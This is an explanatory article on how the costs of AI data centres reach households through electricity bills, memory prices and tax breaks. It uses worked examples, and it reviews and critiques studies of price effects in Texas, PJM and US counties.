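# Who pays for AI infrastructure: electricity bills, chip shortages and device prices

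## What does it mean to bear the cost of AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres (buildings full of servers) that train and run artificial-intelligence models, the chips inside them, and the power plants and lines that supply their electricity. The companies that build data centres initially pay for them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). Not all of this spending is on AI equipment. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, for example, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm.

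Spending on AI infrastructure is large enough that it can raise prices for other people who buy the same things, and they then bear some of the cost. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up worse or better off once prices have adjusted, regardless of who paid the first bill. A household that has never used a chatbot can bear part of the cost of AI infrastructure, and the owner of an old power plant can gain from it without doing anything new.

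### What AI data centres buy

Four inputs matter most here: electricity, connections to the grid, AI chips and memory chips.

US data centres used 177–192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 4.5% of the US total, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) from EPRI, a research institute that works closely with electric utilities. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. EPRI expects data centres' share to reach 9–17% by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how many planned projects will go ahead. The 9% case includes most of the sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, while the 17% case includes all the sites in both groups and 30% of those in early planning.

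These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that handle email, online shopping and video. EPRI attributes only 15–25% of data-centre electricity to AI, which is roughly 1% of US consumption. But *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI servers alone will use 55% of data-centre electricity by 2030, not counting their cooling.

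Whereas EPRI starts from lists of building projects, Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from forecast shipments of chips and servers and estimate how much power each one draws. Their central estimate for 2030 is 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. The two methods give reassuringly similar results, though both assume that the industry broadly carries out its present plans. EPRI's projections are also about 60% higher than the ones it published in 2024, so these numbers can change a lot in two years.

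National shares don't show how concentrated the demand is. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI estimates the share could be 41–59% by 2030.

Data centres buy a grid connection separately from the electricity that flows through it. The utility must be able to deliver the most power a site might draw, even if the site usually draws much less. Smith and colleagues' central estimate of 649 TWh a year equals an average draw of about 74 gigawatts (GW). Data centres are thought to use only about half of the connection capacity they request, because they hold much of it in reserve for failures and maintenance, so the connections would have to total about 148 GW. A single large site can request 100 to 1,000 megawatts, which EPRI equates to 80,000–800,000 homes. EPRI warns against treating the sum of announced megawatts as demand, because sites take years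 to fill and their actual peaks are well below the announced capacity.

Smith and colleagues estimate that just over seven million AI accelerators (the specialised processors that do most of the computing) were shipped in 2024, and they expect 19 million in 2030. They treat these counts as uncertain, partly because the trend is towards fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Each accelerator needs its own memory and each server needs more, so buying more AI chips also means buying more memory. Google said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on the data centres that house them.

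### What a household electricity bill pays for

Most of the argument about households has been over electricity, and it is hard to follow without knowing what is on the bill. The table uses the descriptions in Delmarva Power's *Why your electric bill is going up* (2026), a leaflet for Delaware customers, and PJM's *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), a briefing on Ohio bills. PJM operates the largest US power grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC.

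| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself, hour by hour | The wholesale market, where generators sell to the companies that supply customers |
| Capacity | A promise from power plants to be available when demand peaks | A regional auction, under federally approved rules |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines from power plants to the local network | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
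| Distribution | Local poles and wires, their maintenance, customer service | The state utility commission |
| Taxes and surcharges | Taxes, energy-efficiency programmes, help for poorer customers | Legislatures and regulators |

Most electricity bills combine energy and capacity into one charge called "supply" or "generation", which is the largest single part of the bill. PPL Electric Utilities' *Understanding Your Bill* splits each dollar of a 2026 household bill in Pennsylvania into 48 cents for supply, 17 for transmission, 27 for local delivery and 8 for state mandates and taxes. The wholesale market is the best guide to how the 48 cents divides between energy and capacity. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent body that audits PJM's markets, found that energy made up 63.5% of the total cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026 and capacity 17.1%. If PPL bought the two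 in the same proportions, its 48 cents would be about 38 cents of energy and 10 of capacity.

How much of an electricity bill is set by regulators rather than markets depends on where one lives. In some states a commission sets the whole price, while in others, including Pennsylvania, power plants compete and only the wires are regulated. In *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026), Ryan Crow of the free-market think tank R Street Institute breaks down his own household's bill. He owed $242.32 for 983 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and regulators had set $122.63 of that, just over half. The $122.63 includes transmission, which the bill lists under "supply" although no competitive market sets its price.

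However, no single regulator is responsible for that half. The utility commission in Washington, DC (DCPSC) estimates in *Understanding Your Electric Bill* that it controls only about 27% of a standard bill there. The rest comes from regional supply prices and from charges that legislators and other bodies have imposed. A household that complains to its local commission about a data centre may well find that the commission has no control over the part of the bill that went up.

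### Three ways the cost can reach someone else

A data centre can raise the market price of things that other people buy. Electricity buyers in the same market at the same time pay much the same price, so when a large new customer pushes that price up, it rises for everyone. The same holds for memory chips, but their market is global, so a phone buyer in a country with no AI data centres can pay more because of data centres in Virginia.

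Regulated charges work differently. When a utility builds a new substation and a stretch of line, it documents its costs before the state commission and asks to charge rates that recover them, plus an allowed return, as Kiran Garimella explains in Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). The commission then sets household rates for the utility's entire territory, so a building in one town can affect bills in all the others. Large customers usually pay separate rates meant to reflect what it costs to serve them. How much households pay therefore depends on how officials divide the costs. The charges are slow to reach bills because major lines take years to plan and build, and their costs enter rates only afterwards.

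The last way people can bear the cost is through taxes, mostly not the taxes on their electricity bills. EPRI finds that tax breaks and other state and local incentives still play a key part, in most cases, in where data centres go. If a company would have built in a state anyway, the tax it does not pay is a loss to that state's other taxpayers, who must pay more or accept fewer services. If it came only because of the tax break, the state has lost no revenue it would otherwise have had, and it may collect some from the site. Whether a tax break looks like a subsidy from residents or a bargain for them therefore depends on what one thinks the company would have done without it.

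### A worked example

Market prices are the hardest of the three to reason about, because no one decides to charge the cost to anyone else. In a hypothetical market, sellers have 100 units, cannot make more, and sell them all at $10 each. For every dollar the price rises, the existing buyers buy 5 fewer units. Then a new buyer arrives who will buy 20 units at any price.

With the newcomer, buyers want 120 units at $10, but only 100 are available. The existing buyers buy 5 fewer units for every $1 the price rises, so the price rises by $4, to $14. At that price, the existing buyers get 80 units and the newcomer gets 20.

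The existing buyers lose $360. They pay $4 more for each of the 80 units they still buy, which comes to $320. They lose another $40 on the 20 units they gave up, which were worth between $10 and $14 each to them, $12 on average, and had cost $10.

The sellers gain $400, which is $4 on each of 100 units. Economists call this gain a scarcity rent, the extra profit that sellers earn when demand exceeds what they can produce. It is also a transfer, because the higher price moves money from buyers to sellers with no additional output in return. Existing buyers pay $320 of the $400. The new buyer pays the other $80, since it spends $280 on units that would have cost $200 at the old price.

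The new buyer has paid the market price for everything it bought, but the existing buyers are still $360 worse off. A technology company can therefore be right that it pays for all the power it uses, even if it has raised its neighbours' bills.

If supply then grows by 20 units at the old cost of $10 each, it meets the full demand of 120 units and the price returns to $10. Existing buyers pay what they did originally, and sellers earn no scarcity rent. The new buyer pays $200 for its 20 units, which exactly covers their resource cost (the labour, fuel and equipment used to make them).

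| Units of supply added | Price | Existing buyers lose | Sellers gain | New buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 | $360 | $400 | $280 |
| 10 | $12 | $190 | $220 | $240 |
| 20 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $200 |

The result depends heavily on how readily the existing buyers cut back. If they gave up only 2 units for each extra dollar, the price would have to rise by $10, to $20, for them to release the 20 units, and they would lose $900. Electricity is probably closer to this case. Most households pay a seasonal average price, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, so they do not notice when the wholesale price jumps on a hot afternoon and have no reason to switch anything off.

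The assumption that the new buyer will pay any price is an exaggeration, though perhaps not a large one. When memory became more expensive in early 2026, Microsoft and Meta raised their spending forecasts, and Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware. That $25 billion corresponds to the $80 premium in the example, so AI companies bear part of the cost of the shortage they are causing.

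The existing buyer is often a firm that sells on to somebody else and may be able to hand on some of its higher cost. The share of a cost increase that reaches the final buyer's price is called pass-through. If a phone maker pays $40 more for memory and raises its price by $30, pass-through is 75%, and the other $10 comes out of the maker's profits. Where a utility buys power for its customers, pass-through is complete by design for the supply part of the bill. PPL, for example, charges customers what the power cost, without markup, and resets the price every June and December. Cost increases therefore take a while to reach customers, and since supply is about half the bill, a 10% rise in supply costs raises the whole bill by about 5%.

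All of this assumes we know what the price would have been without the new buyer. This price, called the counterfactual, can't be observed and has to be estimated. Suppose the price rises from $10 to $14, but more expensive fuel would have raised it to $12 anyway. The new buyer then caused only $2 of the $4 increase. Researchers usually estimate the counterfactual from similar places without data centres. But if a data centre raises prices across a whole region, the comparison places pay more too, and the difference between the places misses that increase. Garimella acknowledges this limitation in his own comparison of ZIP codes, which he did not design to detect regional price effects.

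Power and memory follow the example to the extent that their supply is slow to grow. A data centre can be running within a few years, while power plants and transmission lines often take many. In PJM's region, new plants with 4,900, 4,800 and 2,700 megawatts of capacity connected in the last three years, and projects totalling some 53,000 megawatts have permission to connect but have mostly not started building. PJM says that developers blame global supply chains, financing, and local siting and permits. Memory factories also take years to build, and meanwhile memory makers have been moving existing production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that sits beside AI chips. New supply doesn't always bring the old price back, either. If the extra units in the example cost $12 to make instead of $10, the price would settle at $12 and the existing buyers would keep losing $190.

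## How does a new data centre change other customers' electricity bills?

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. It buys a great deal of electricity, and part of what it pays goes towards wires and power plants that the other customers would otherwise have to pay for alone. But it can also force the utility to run more expensive plants, build new ones and reinforce its lines. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has and how the state sets electricity prices.

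### From new demand to the bill

The cost of poles, wires and substations stays much the same however much electricity flows through them. Utilities recover a large part of this fixed cost through the charge per kWh, so the more kWh they sell, the lower that charge can be. Data centres are good at spreading fixed costs because they run day and night, according to EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026). A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hour. Average demand on the US system is only about 55% of the peak, while planners usually assume 70–90% for data centres. At 85%, a data centre buys over 50% more kWh per megawatt of peak demand than the average customer. This advantage disappears if the utility builds for the full connection the data centre asked for, because the data centre may use only about half of it.

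More demand also means running plants that are more expensive to operate, because grid operators start with the cheapest and work upwards. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the running costs of 3,368 fossil-fuel generating units. Coal units averaged 3.1 cents per kWh, gas units 4.7 cents and oil units 35.6 cents, and the gas units alone ranged from 1.4 to 56 cents. Extra demand that adds little to costs on a mild night can therefore be very expensive to meet on a hot afternoon. It can also be expensive in spring and autumn, when many plants close for maintenance. Kay and colleagues found that data centres raised generation costs by several percentage points more in those seasons than in summer or winter.

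Data centres can also raise the price of gas for everybody, because power plants burn more of it to supply them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres accounted for about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024. They expect that this had little effect on prices, because the US exports gas and its price follows the much larger world market. However, they add that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has filled US export terminals to capacity, which again separates the US gas price from the world price.

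If the existing plants and lines can't meet the new demand, someone has to build more. This can benefit other customers, because a new plant may be cheaper to run than the old ones it displaces. Many utilities are also replacing ageing equipment anyway, so a data centre can share a cost that existing customers would have borne alone. But if the utility builds and the data centre never arrives, closes early or takes years to fill, the remaining customers pay for equipment that nobody needs. Utilities have often overestimated demand, according to Charles Hua of the consumer group PowerLines, quoted in *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026).

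Congestion on power lines can make electricity more expensive in one place than in another. Suppose a town gets its electricity over a line that can carry 1,000 megawatts from distant plants charging 3 cents per kWh, and its only local plant charges 6 cents. While the town uses 900 megawatts, everyone pays 3 cents. If a 200-megawatt data centre opens, the local plant has to supply the 100 megawatts that the line can't carry. In most US wholesale markets, the local plant then sets the price for the whole town, so customers pay 6 cents even for the power that comes over the line.

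A grid needs enough power plants to cover its highest demand, with some margin for breakdowns. With a 15% margin, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts at the peak needs 115 megawatts of plants. A regulated utility builds or contracts for these plants and includes the cost in its rates. In regions with capacity auctions, every plant gets the same price, so if data centres make capacity scarce, everyone's capacity charge goes up, as it has in PJM. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak pays about $110 a year for capacity when the price is $100 per megawatt-day, and about $330 when it is $300.

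### Average costs and market prices

In much of the Southeast and West, one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires. Its customers pay roughly the average cost of all its plants. When the utility starts up an expensive plant for a data centre, all customers share the extra cost of that plant's output but still get the cheap plants' output at cost.

In states such as Texas and Pennsylvania, power plants sell into a wholesale market where the most expensive plant needed in each hour sets the price for all of them. When a data centre pushes that price up, an old plant whose costs haven't changed earns more per kWh, and customers pay the difference. Long-term contracts limit the increase, because power a supplier has already bought at a fixed price doesn't get more expensive until the contract ends. Kay and colleagues expect regulated utilities to return such gains to their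 customers eventually, whereas in market states the generators keep them.

Hua thinks data centres have more potential to lower prices in the regulated states, though he doesn't take it for granted. Spare capacity matters in both systems. Plautz and Marshall contrast North Dakota with PJM. North Dakota's grid had plenty of cheap wind power, and prices fell as large new customers used it. PJM's grid was already congested when the data centres came.

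### A utility with one large new customer

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year. It has $600 million of fixed costs, or 6 cents per kWh, and pays 4 cents per kWh for energy, so it charges everyone 10 cents. A new data centre then buys 1 TWh a year at the same rate. The utility has to run more expensive plants, which raises its energy cost to 4.3 cents per kWh.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Energy cost per kWh | Rate per kWh |
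|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $600 million | 10 TWh | 4.0 cents | 10.00 cents |
| Data centre, no new network cost | $600 million | 11 TWh | 4.3 cents | 9.75 cents |
| Data centre, $27 million of new cost | $627 million | 11 TWh | 4.3 cents | 10.00 cents |
| Data centre, $120 million of new cost | $720 million | 11 TWh | 4.3 cents | 10.85 cents |
| $120 million of new cost, data centre leaves | $720 million | 10 TWh | 4.0 cents | 11.20 cents |

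If the utility doesn't need to build anything, the rate falls to 9.75 cents per kWh. The extra sales reduce the fixed cost from 6 cents per kWh to 5.45, which more than offsets the 0.3-cent rise in energy costs, and the other customers save about $25 million a year in total. But if the utility has to spend $120 million a year on new lines and substations, the rate rises to 10.85 cents and the other customers pay about $85 million a year more.

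The break-even is $27 million a year, enough to repay about $320 million of construction over 40 years at 8% interest. The same data centre can therefore lower other customers' bills if it connects beside a strong substation, or raise them if it connects at the end of a weak line.

The effect on bills also depends on the split between fixed and energy costs. Suppose the utility had $300 million of fixed costs and paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy, which again gives a rate of 10 cents. If the data centre raised the energy cost by the same 7.5%, the rate would rise to 10.25 cents even without new construction, because the higher energy cost would outweigh the saving from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

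The $73 million increase in the energy bill can arise in two ways. If a regulated utility pays only what its plants cost to run, the extra plants it uses would have to cost 7.3 cents per kWh. In a market state, the price-setting plant would only have to cost 4.3 cents instead of 4, because the utility pays that price for everything it buys. The bill then rises by the same amount with a much smaller change in real costs. In the market case, $30 million of the increase is a transfer, because the utility pays an extra 0.3 cents per kWh on the 10 TWh that existing customers were already buying.

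### When a new customer lowers the average price

A new customer lowers the average price if serving it costs less per kWh than customers already pay on average. In the example, the data centre adds $73 million of energy costs for 1 TWh, or 7.3 cents per kWh, which is below the existing average of 10 cents. The break-even point is another $27 million of network costs, which would bring the total to 10 cents per kWh.

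Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, derived the rule for a whole power system. They modelled a planner who runs the plants as cheaply as possible hour by hour and adds capacity whenever it is worth the cost. If nothing prevents the planner from building, average prices fall when:

average price > marginal running cost + (1 + reserve margin) × net cost of new capacity

All costs and prices are in cents per kWh. The marginal running cost is mainly the cost of fuel for one more kWh. The net cost of new capacity is the cost of building and maintaining it, spread over its output, minus the savings from using it in place of plants that are more expensive to run. If the grid has spare capacity, this net cost is zero, and new demand lowers the average price whenever one more kWh costs less to generate than customers pay for it.

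Some researchers think a new data centre would lower the average electricity price nearly everywhere in the US, because supplying more power costs less per kWh than customers already pay. In the Northeast in 2014–2016, for instance, wholesale power cost around 4 cents per kWh, while customers paid over 10 cents. Building an efficient gas plant typically adds about 2 cents per kWh, and the current turbine shortage has raised that by about 60%. With a 15% reserve margin, the plant adds about 3.7 cents, which brings the total to 7.7 cents, so the average price should still fall.

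That calculation includes a power plant but no new transmission lines or substations, whose cost would have to fit within the remaining gap of about 2 cents. It also compares the cost of serving the data centre with the average price, but large customers usually pay less than the average. If a data centre costs 7.7 cents per kWh to serve and pays 7, other customers have to cover the difference, even if the average price across all customers falls.

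The condition also applies only to small increases in demand that the grid can keep up with. For a large increase in a market state with no long-term contracts, Watten and colleagues write the rise in total cost as:

ΔD × (p + λ) + D × (Δp + Δλ)

Here D is existing demand, ΔD is the new demand, p is the wholesale price of energy and λ is the price of capacity. At the old prices, the new customer's power costs ΔD × (p + λ). If prices rise by Δp and Δλ, existing customers pay existing plants an extra D × (Δp + Δλ). This can be large even when Δp is tiny, because the increase applies to every kWh they use.

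Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres slightly lowered average household rates between 2015 and 2024. But as *AI for AI* (2026) points out, demand grew modestly in those years and the grid had spare capacity. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that US electricity use grew by only 0.5% a year between 2005 and 2025. The new supply that utilities needed was relatively cheap, and most of the recent growth in costs came from transmission and distribution, according to *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group. Cost-spreading works best under these conditions, which are disappearing in some places. EPRI cites a projection that about half of the jurisdictions in North America could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

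### What Texas households might pay

Texas is a useful test of these ideas because it has a wholesale market and is planning data centres on a huge scale. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if 371 data-centre projects there reached their announced size by 2030. Together the projects could draw 38.9 GW, of which about 8 GW is already operating. Zhou and colleagues placed each project at its reported location and assumed it would run at about 90% of its capacity.

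The study used two models. The first calculated the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission to meet demand from May to October, in three-hour steps. The study ran this model with the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023, with and without the data centres, and compared average wholesale prices. The second model was a synthetic grid that resembles the Texas network without copying its actual lines. It showed which lines and transformers the data centres would overload if any other part of the network failed. Reinforcing those lines and transformers would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year.

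| Modelled increase in household electricity cost | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 |
| – through wholesale prices | 1.12 |
| – through transmission charges | 0.52 |
| New gas plants also allowed beside data centres | 0.92 |
| Data centres left out of transmission cost-sharing | 1.87 |
| Range across the five weather years | 1.28–2.26 |

In the main case, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month during the summer season. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission for 32%. Most of the wholesale increase comes from the higher cost of generating more power. Congestion adds almost nothing on average over the five years, because the model can add transmission lines wherever they are worthwhile. When Zhou and colleagues let it add only plants and batteries, annual investment rose from $4.5 billion to $16.7 billion. Prices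 somewhere on the grid then exceeded the legal cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 136–407 of the season's 1,464 three-hour intervals, compared with one to three when the model could also add lines.

The amount of new infrastructure needed depends heavily on where the data centres are. If nothing new were built, adding 5 GW of data centres at Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the season, while adding them at Childress, in the north-west of the state, would leave 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet. The main case allows new gas plants only where gas plants already stand, and 35% of the announced data-centre demand is elsewhere. Allowing gas plants beside all the data centres cuts the wholesale part of the household increase from 1.12 to 0.46 cents, but the transmission part falls only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents because the lines still need reinforcing in case one of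 them fails. These savings assume that plants cost no more to build at the new sites. If they cost 50% more, the optimiser builds almost as much transmission as in the main case.

The 1.12 cents is largely a transfer from households to the owners of power plants, because the data centres raise the market price from $26 to $38 per MWh. The transmission part is a resource cost, and the question is who should cover it. Texas divides transmission costs according to each customer's demand at the grid's monthly peaks from June to September. Under this rule the data centres pay $0.82 billion of the $2.7 billion a year, about 30%, even though the estimate includes only grid reinforcement that they make necessary.

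If data centres paid none of this cost, the household increase would be 1.87 cents. A data centre could come close to paying none of it by using its own generators during the four peaks. A 2025 Texas law requires a review of the rule.

The Texas results are compatible with those of Watten and colleagues. Spread over the roughly 307 TWh a year that the data centres would use, the $2.7 billion in line costs comes to 0.9 cents per kWh. Adding the 7.7 cents for energy and a new gas plant gives 8.6 cents, which is still below the average price of 10 cents in the Northeast example. This is only a rough check, because it combines Northeastern power prices with Texan line costs. But it suggests that a regulated utility could serve such customers without raising its average price, and that households in the Texas model lose mainly because the market pays every plant the higher price.

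The 1.64-cent estimate could be too high or too low. The optimiser assigns a full year's cost of new plants to the six months the estimate covers, which tends to raise the modelled price. The transmission part counts only the new reinforcement. It doesn't subtract what other customers would save because, under the same rule, data centres would also take over about 30% of the cost of Texas's existing lines.

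On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues leave out any part of a price above the $5,000 cap, and new plants in the model earn much of their money in the few hours when prices exceed it. They also tried an approximation of how Texas prices scarcity, which adds a payment for reserves when supplies run short. The wholesale part of the increase was then 0.81 cents per kWh with 2023 weather but 2.34–2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. Adding transmission would bring the increase to around 3 cents per kWh in most years, nearly double the main estimate.

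The two models also give very different transmission costs. New lines cost $0.14 billion a year in the optimiser and $2.7 billion in the engineering model, because only the engineering model accounts for the effects of individual line failures. Zhou and colleagues add the wholesale result from one model to the transmission result from the other without recalculating prices on the reinforced grid. They describe the results as modelled impacts under their assumptions, not forecasts of actual bills. Any rise in bills would also be delayed for many Texans, because they have fixed-price contracts and their retailers would absorb the increase until those contracts ended.

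Many of the announced projects will probably never open, but the effect does not shrink in proportion. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the effect is still 0.67 cents, 60% of what it would be with all of it. Once a market needs any new plants, the price has to rise far enough to pay for them, and every existing plant receives that price too.

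## Have data centres raised household electricity prices so far?

The Texas figures are projections for 2030, but many Americans think data centres are already raising their bills. In a Heatmap Pro poll in summer 2025, 28% of respondents blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. By early summer 2026 the share was 53%, according to *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank. Economists who have tried to measure the effect disagree on whether data centres have raised or lowered prices. Most of their estimates are small, and they cover years when the grid had more spare capacity than it does now.

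### What has happened to prices

The average US household paid a little over 17 cents per kWh in 2025, up 33% from about 13 cents in 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) figures reported by the trade publication Utility Dive. Commercial rates rose by 26% and industrial rates by 27%.

Most of this increase was general inflation. After adjusting for it, LBNL found that the average price across all customers was only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019, and nearly all of that came from a 2.6% rise between 2024 and 2025. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July, ends with 2025, the latest full year.

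Data centres were growing quickly in 2025, but other costs of supplying electricity were rising too. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consulting firm E3, lists more expensive labour, materials and financing, volatile gas prices, wildfire protection and the replacement of old equipment. California's average electricity price rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added few data centres relative to its demand.

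### States where demand grew

US states with growing electricity demand tended to have below-average price increases, according to *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper from Berkeley Lab by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. One might expect the opposite if data centres had been pushing prices up. The laboratory's later figures, for 2019 to 2025, show much the same pattern. Household prices fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska even though commercial and industrial demand grew a lot. In California and New York, demand shrank and prices rose more than almost anywhere else.

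The PJM region, which includes Virginia, was the exception. Data centres there were one of several causes of a jump in capacity prices, which then raised retail bills.

This pattern is a correlation, and prices could easily be affecting demand rather than demand affecting prices. Companies prefer to build data centres in states where they expect power to stay cheap. Households and factories in states with expensive power have a reason to use less or leave. Together, these choices would produce growing demand in cheap states and shrinking demand in expensive ones, even if data centres had no effect on prices.

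### The highway study

Watten and colleagues try to get round this problem with an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centres go but has no other link to electricity prices. They use the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, and long-distance cables mostly run beside the interstates, so states with more planned highway should have more data centres for reasons unconnected with today's electricity prices.

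The method amounts to dividing one difference by another:

effect of data centres = (price difference that goes with extra highway) ÷ (data-centre difference that goes with extra highway)

Suppose states with 10% more highway had 20% more data-centre capacity and 0.7% lower prices than otherwise similar states. If highways affect prices only through data centres, the extra capacity accounts for the whole price difference, so each 10% increase in capacity lowers prices by 0.35%.

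Watten and colleagues' actual estimate is also about 0.35%, which they round to 0.4%. It comes from household prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 GW of data-centre capacity. They use this whole-decade estimate to calculate that data centres lowered the average household's rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. The estimate for 2019–2024 alone is half as large, which would put the fall closer to 3%.

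The highway plan is a rather weak instrument, meaning that it predicts data centres poorly. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts them, is 7.8 in the main version of the study, and economists usually want it to be above 10. With a weak instrument, the estimate comes from dividing by a small, uncertain number, so it can vary widely. Watten and colleagues therefore use a test that remains reliable in this case. It gives a range of 0.1% to 1.2% lower prices for each 10% of extra capacity, which excludes an increase.

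That test does not help if highways affect electricity prices in some other way. Highways bring people and business, which also affect prices, so Watten and colleagues adjust for each state's population and economic output. They argue that highways then affect prices only through fibre. But highways also attract warehouses and factories, whose demand spreads fixed costs as a data centre's does, and population and total output only partly capture that demand. The study can't adjust directly for commercial and industrial electricity sales, because those include sales to data centres. With a weak instrument, even a small effect of this kind becomes a large error, because it too is divided by a small number.

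The highway result also draws no evidence from Texas, California, Florida or New York, though Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia. The 1947 plan never changes, so the study can't follow one state over time and instead compares states within 16 regions. Each of these four states is a region of its own, with no other state to compare it with.

I would put more weight on the simpler comparisons in the same paper. When Watten and colleagues leave out the highways and follow each state over time, 10% more data-centre capacity is associated with household prices only 0.03% lower. When they compare changes from one year to the next, the effect is zero. They think the benefit takes time to appear, but the highway estimate may also reflect something else.

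Data centres probably did not raise household electricity prices in the average state in that decade, but the evidence that they lowered prices is much weaker.

EPRI, which employs two of the paper's three authors, gets most of its money from electric utilities and other power companies, which profit when demand grows. The paper does publish the near-zero results alongside the favourable one. But it leaves out the roughly 7% of household sales where one company supplies the energy and another the wires. Those sales are in states with competing suppliers, where wholesale prices are passed on to customers most directly.

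### Higher prices in some counties

County-level studies tend to find price increases. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, followed about 3,000 US counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. They used a shift-share design, which combines a fixed feature of each place (the share) with growth elsewhere (the shift) to predict how much a local industry would have grown regardless of local conditions.

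The shares in their May 2026 version are each county's distance from an early long-haul fibre hub and its portion of the US urban college population in 1980. The shifts are the growth of data-centre revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the US. A county near a fibre hub should gain more data centres when the industry booms worldwide, and a boom in China is largely unrelated to that county's power prices.

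Alvarez and colleagues estimate that, by 2020, a 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data-centre revenue was associated with a rise of roughly 0.9% in its electricity price. Their estimates for 2005, 2010 and 2015 are nearly the same. But when they compare counties only with others in the same state, the estimate falls to about 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps the counties near fibre hubs were in states where electricity prices were rising anyway. However, comparing counties within a state also misses any increase that a utility spreads across the whole state.

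The size of the effect is also doubtful. The paper's summary table lists the average county's price change between 1995 and 2020 as 0.038. That can hardly mean 3.8%, because the average US price rose by about half, from roughly 7 cents per kWh to between 10 and 11. A rise of 3.8 cents would fit. The formula the paper uses in place of a logarithm leaves very small numbers almost unchanged, so prices entered in dollars would give changes in dollars. If so, the estimated effect of 0.009 means 0.9 cents per kWh, around 8% of the 2020 price. In another version of the calculation, ever having a data centre is associated with a rise of 0.039, which would be 3.9 cents, too large to believe.

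The design has a further weakness. In any period, every county gets the same Chinese growth figure, so the differences between counties come entirely from the shares, and places with many graduates in 1980 have since changed in many other ways. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both shares with measures of where the terrain made long cable routes cheap to build and where a data centre could join the fibre network. They report that the new measures do not systematically predict what happened in counties before the modern data-centre boom, which makes the revised design more credible. They still find higher electricity prices, but these appear later than the gains in jobs.

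Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech studied the narrower question of how electricity prices change after a county's first data centre opens. They took the price change in each of these counties and subtracted the change in similar counties that had no data centre, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, estimate that data centres raised electricity prices by about 5% where a utility's territory is local enough to isolate the effect. Beer and colleagues, citing the underlying paper, report that industrial prices rose by 6.6% and household and commercial prices by 3.6% each between the three years before and the three years after openings from 2010 to 2024. The effect was weaker or not statistically significant where a utility serves many counties. Yue and Zeng regard that as a measurement problem, since a large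 utility spreads its costs over counties with and without new data centres.

Their 5% figure therefore applies mostly to small utilities and small data centres. The median opening in their data was 10 megawatts, whereas companies can request 100 to 1,000 for a large new site. They also can't rule out that companies chose counties that were already growing faster than the rest, and that growth would push up prices even without a data centre.

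A University of Southern California study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt also finds the effect mainly at small utilities, namely co-operatives and municipal utilities. A doubling of data-centre capacity in a utility's territory was associated with 0.62% higher household prices, less than $1 a month for a typical home. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers, showed no significant effect. NCEA, whose brief on the study Hiatt co-wrote, suggests this is because small utilities have less scale and fewer ways of fixing their power costs in advance. The think tank has a clear leaning, since it blames rising rates on wind and solar power, but its brief says the estimates are associations and might overstate the effect of data centres.

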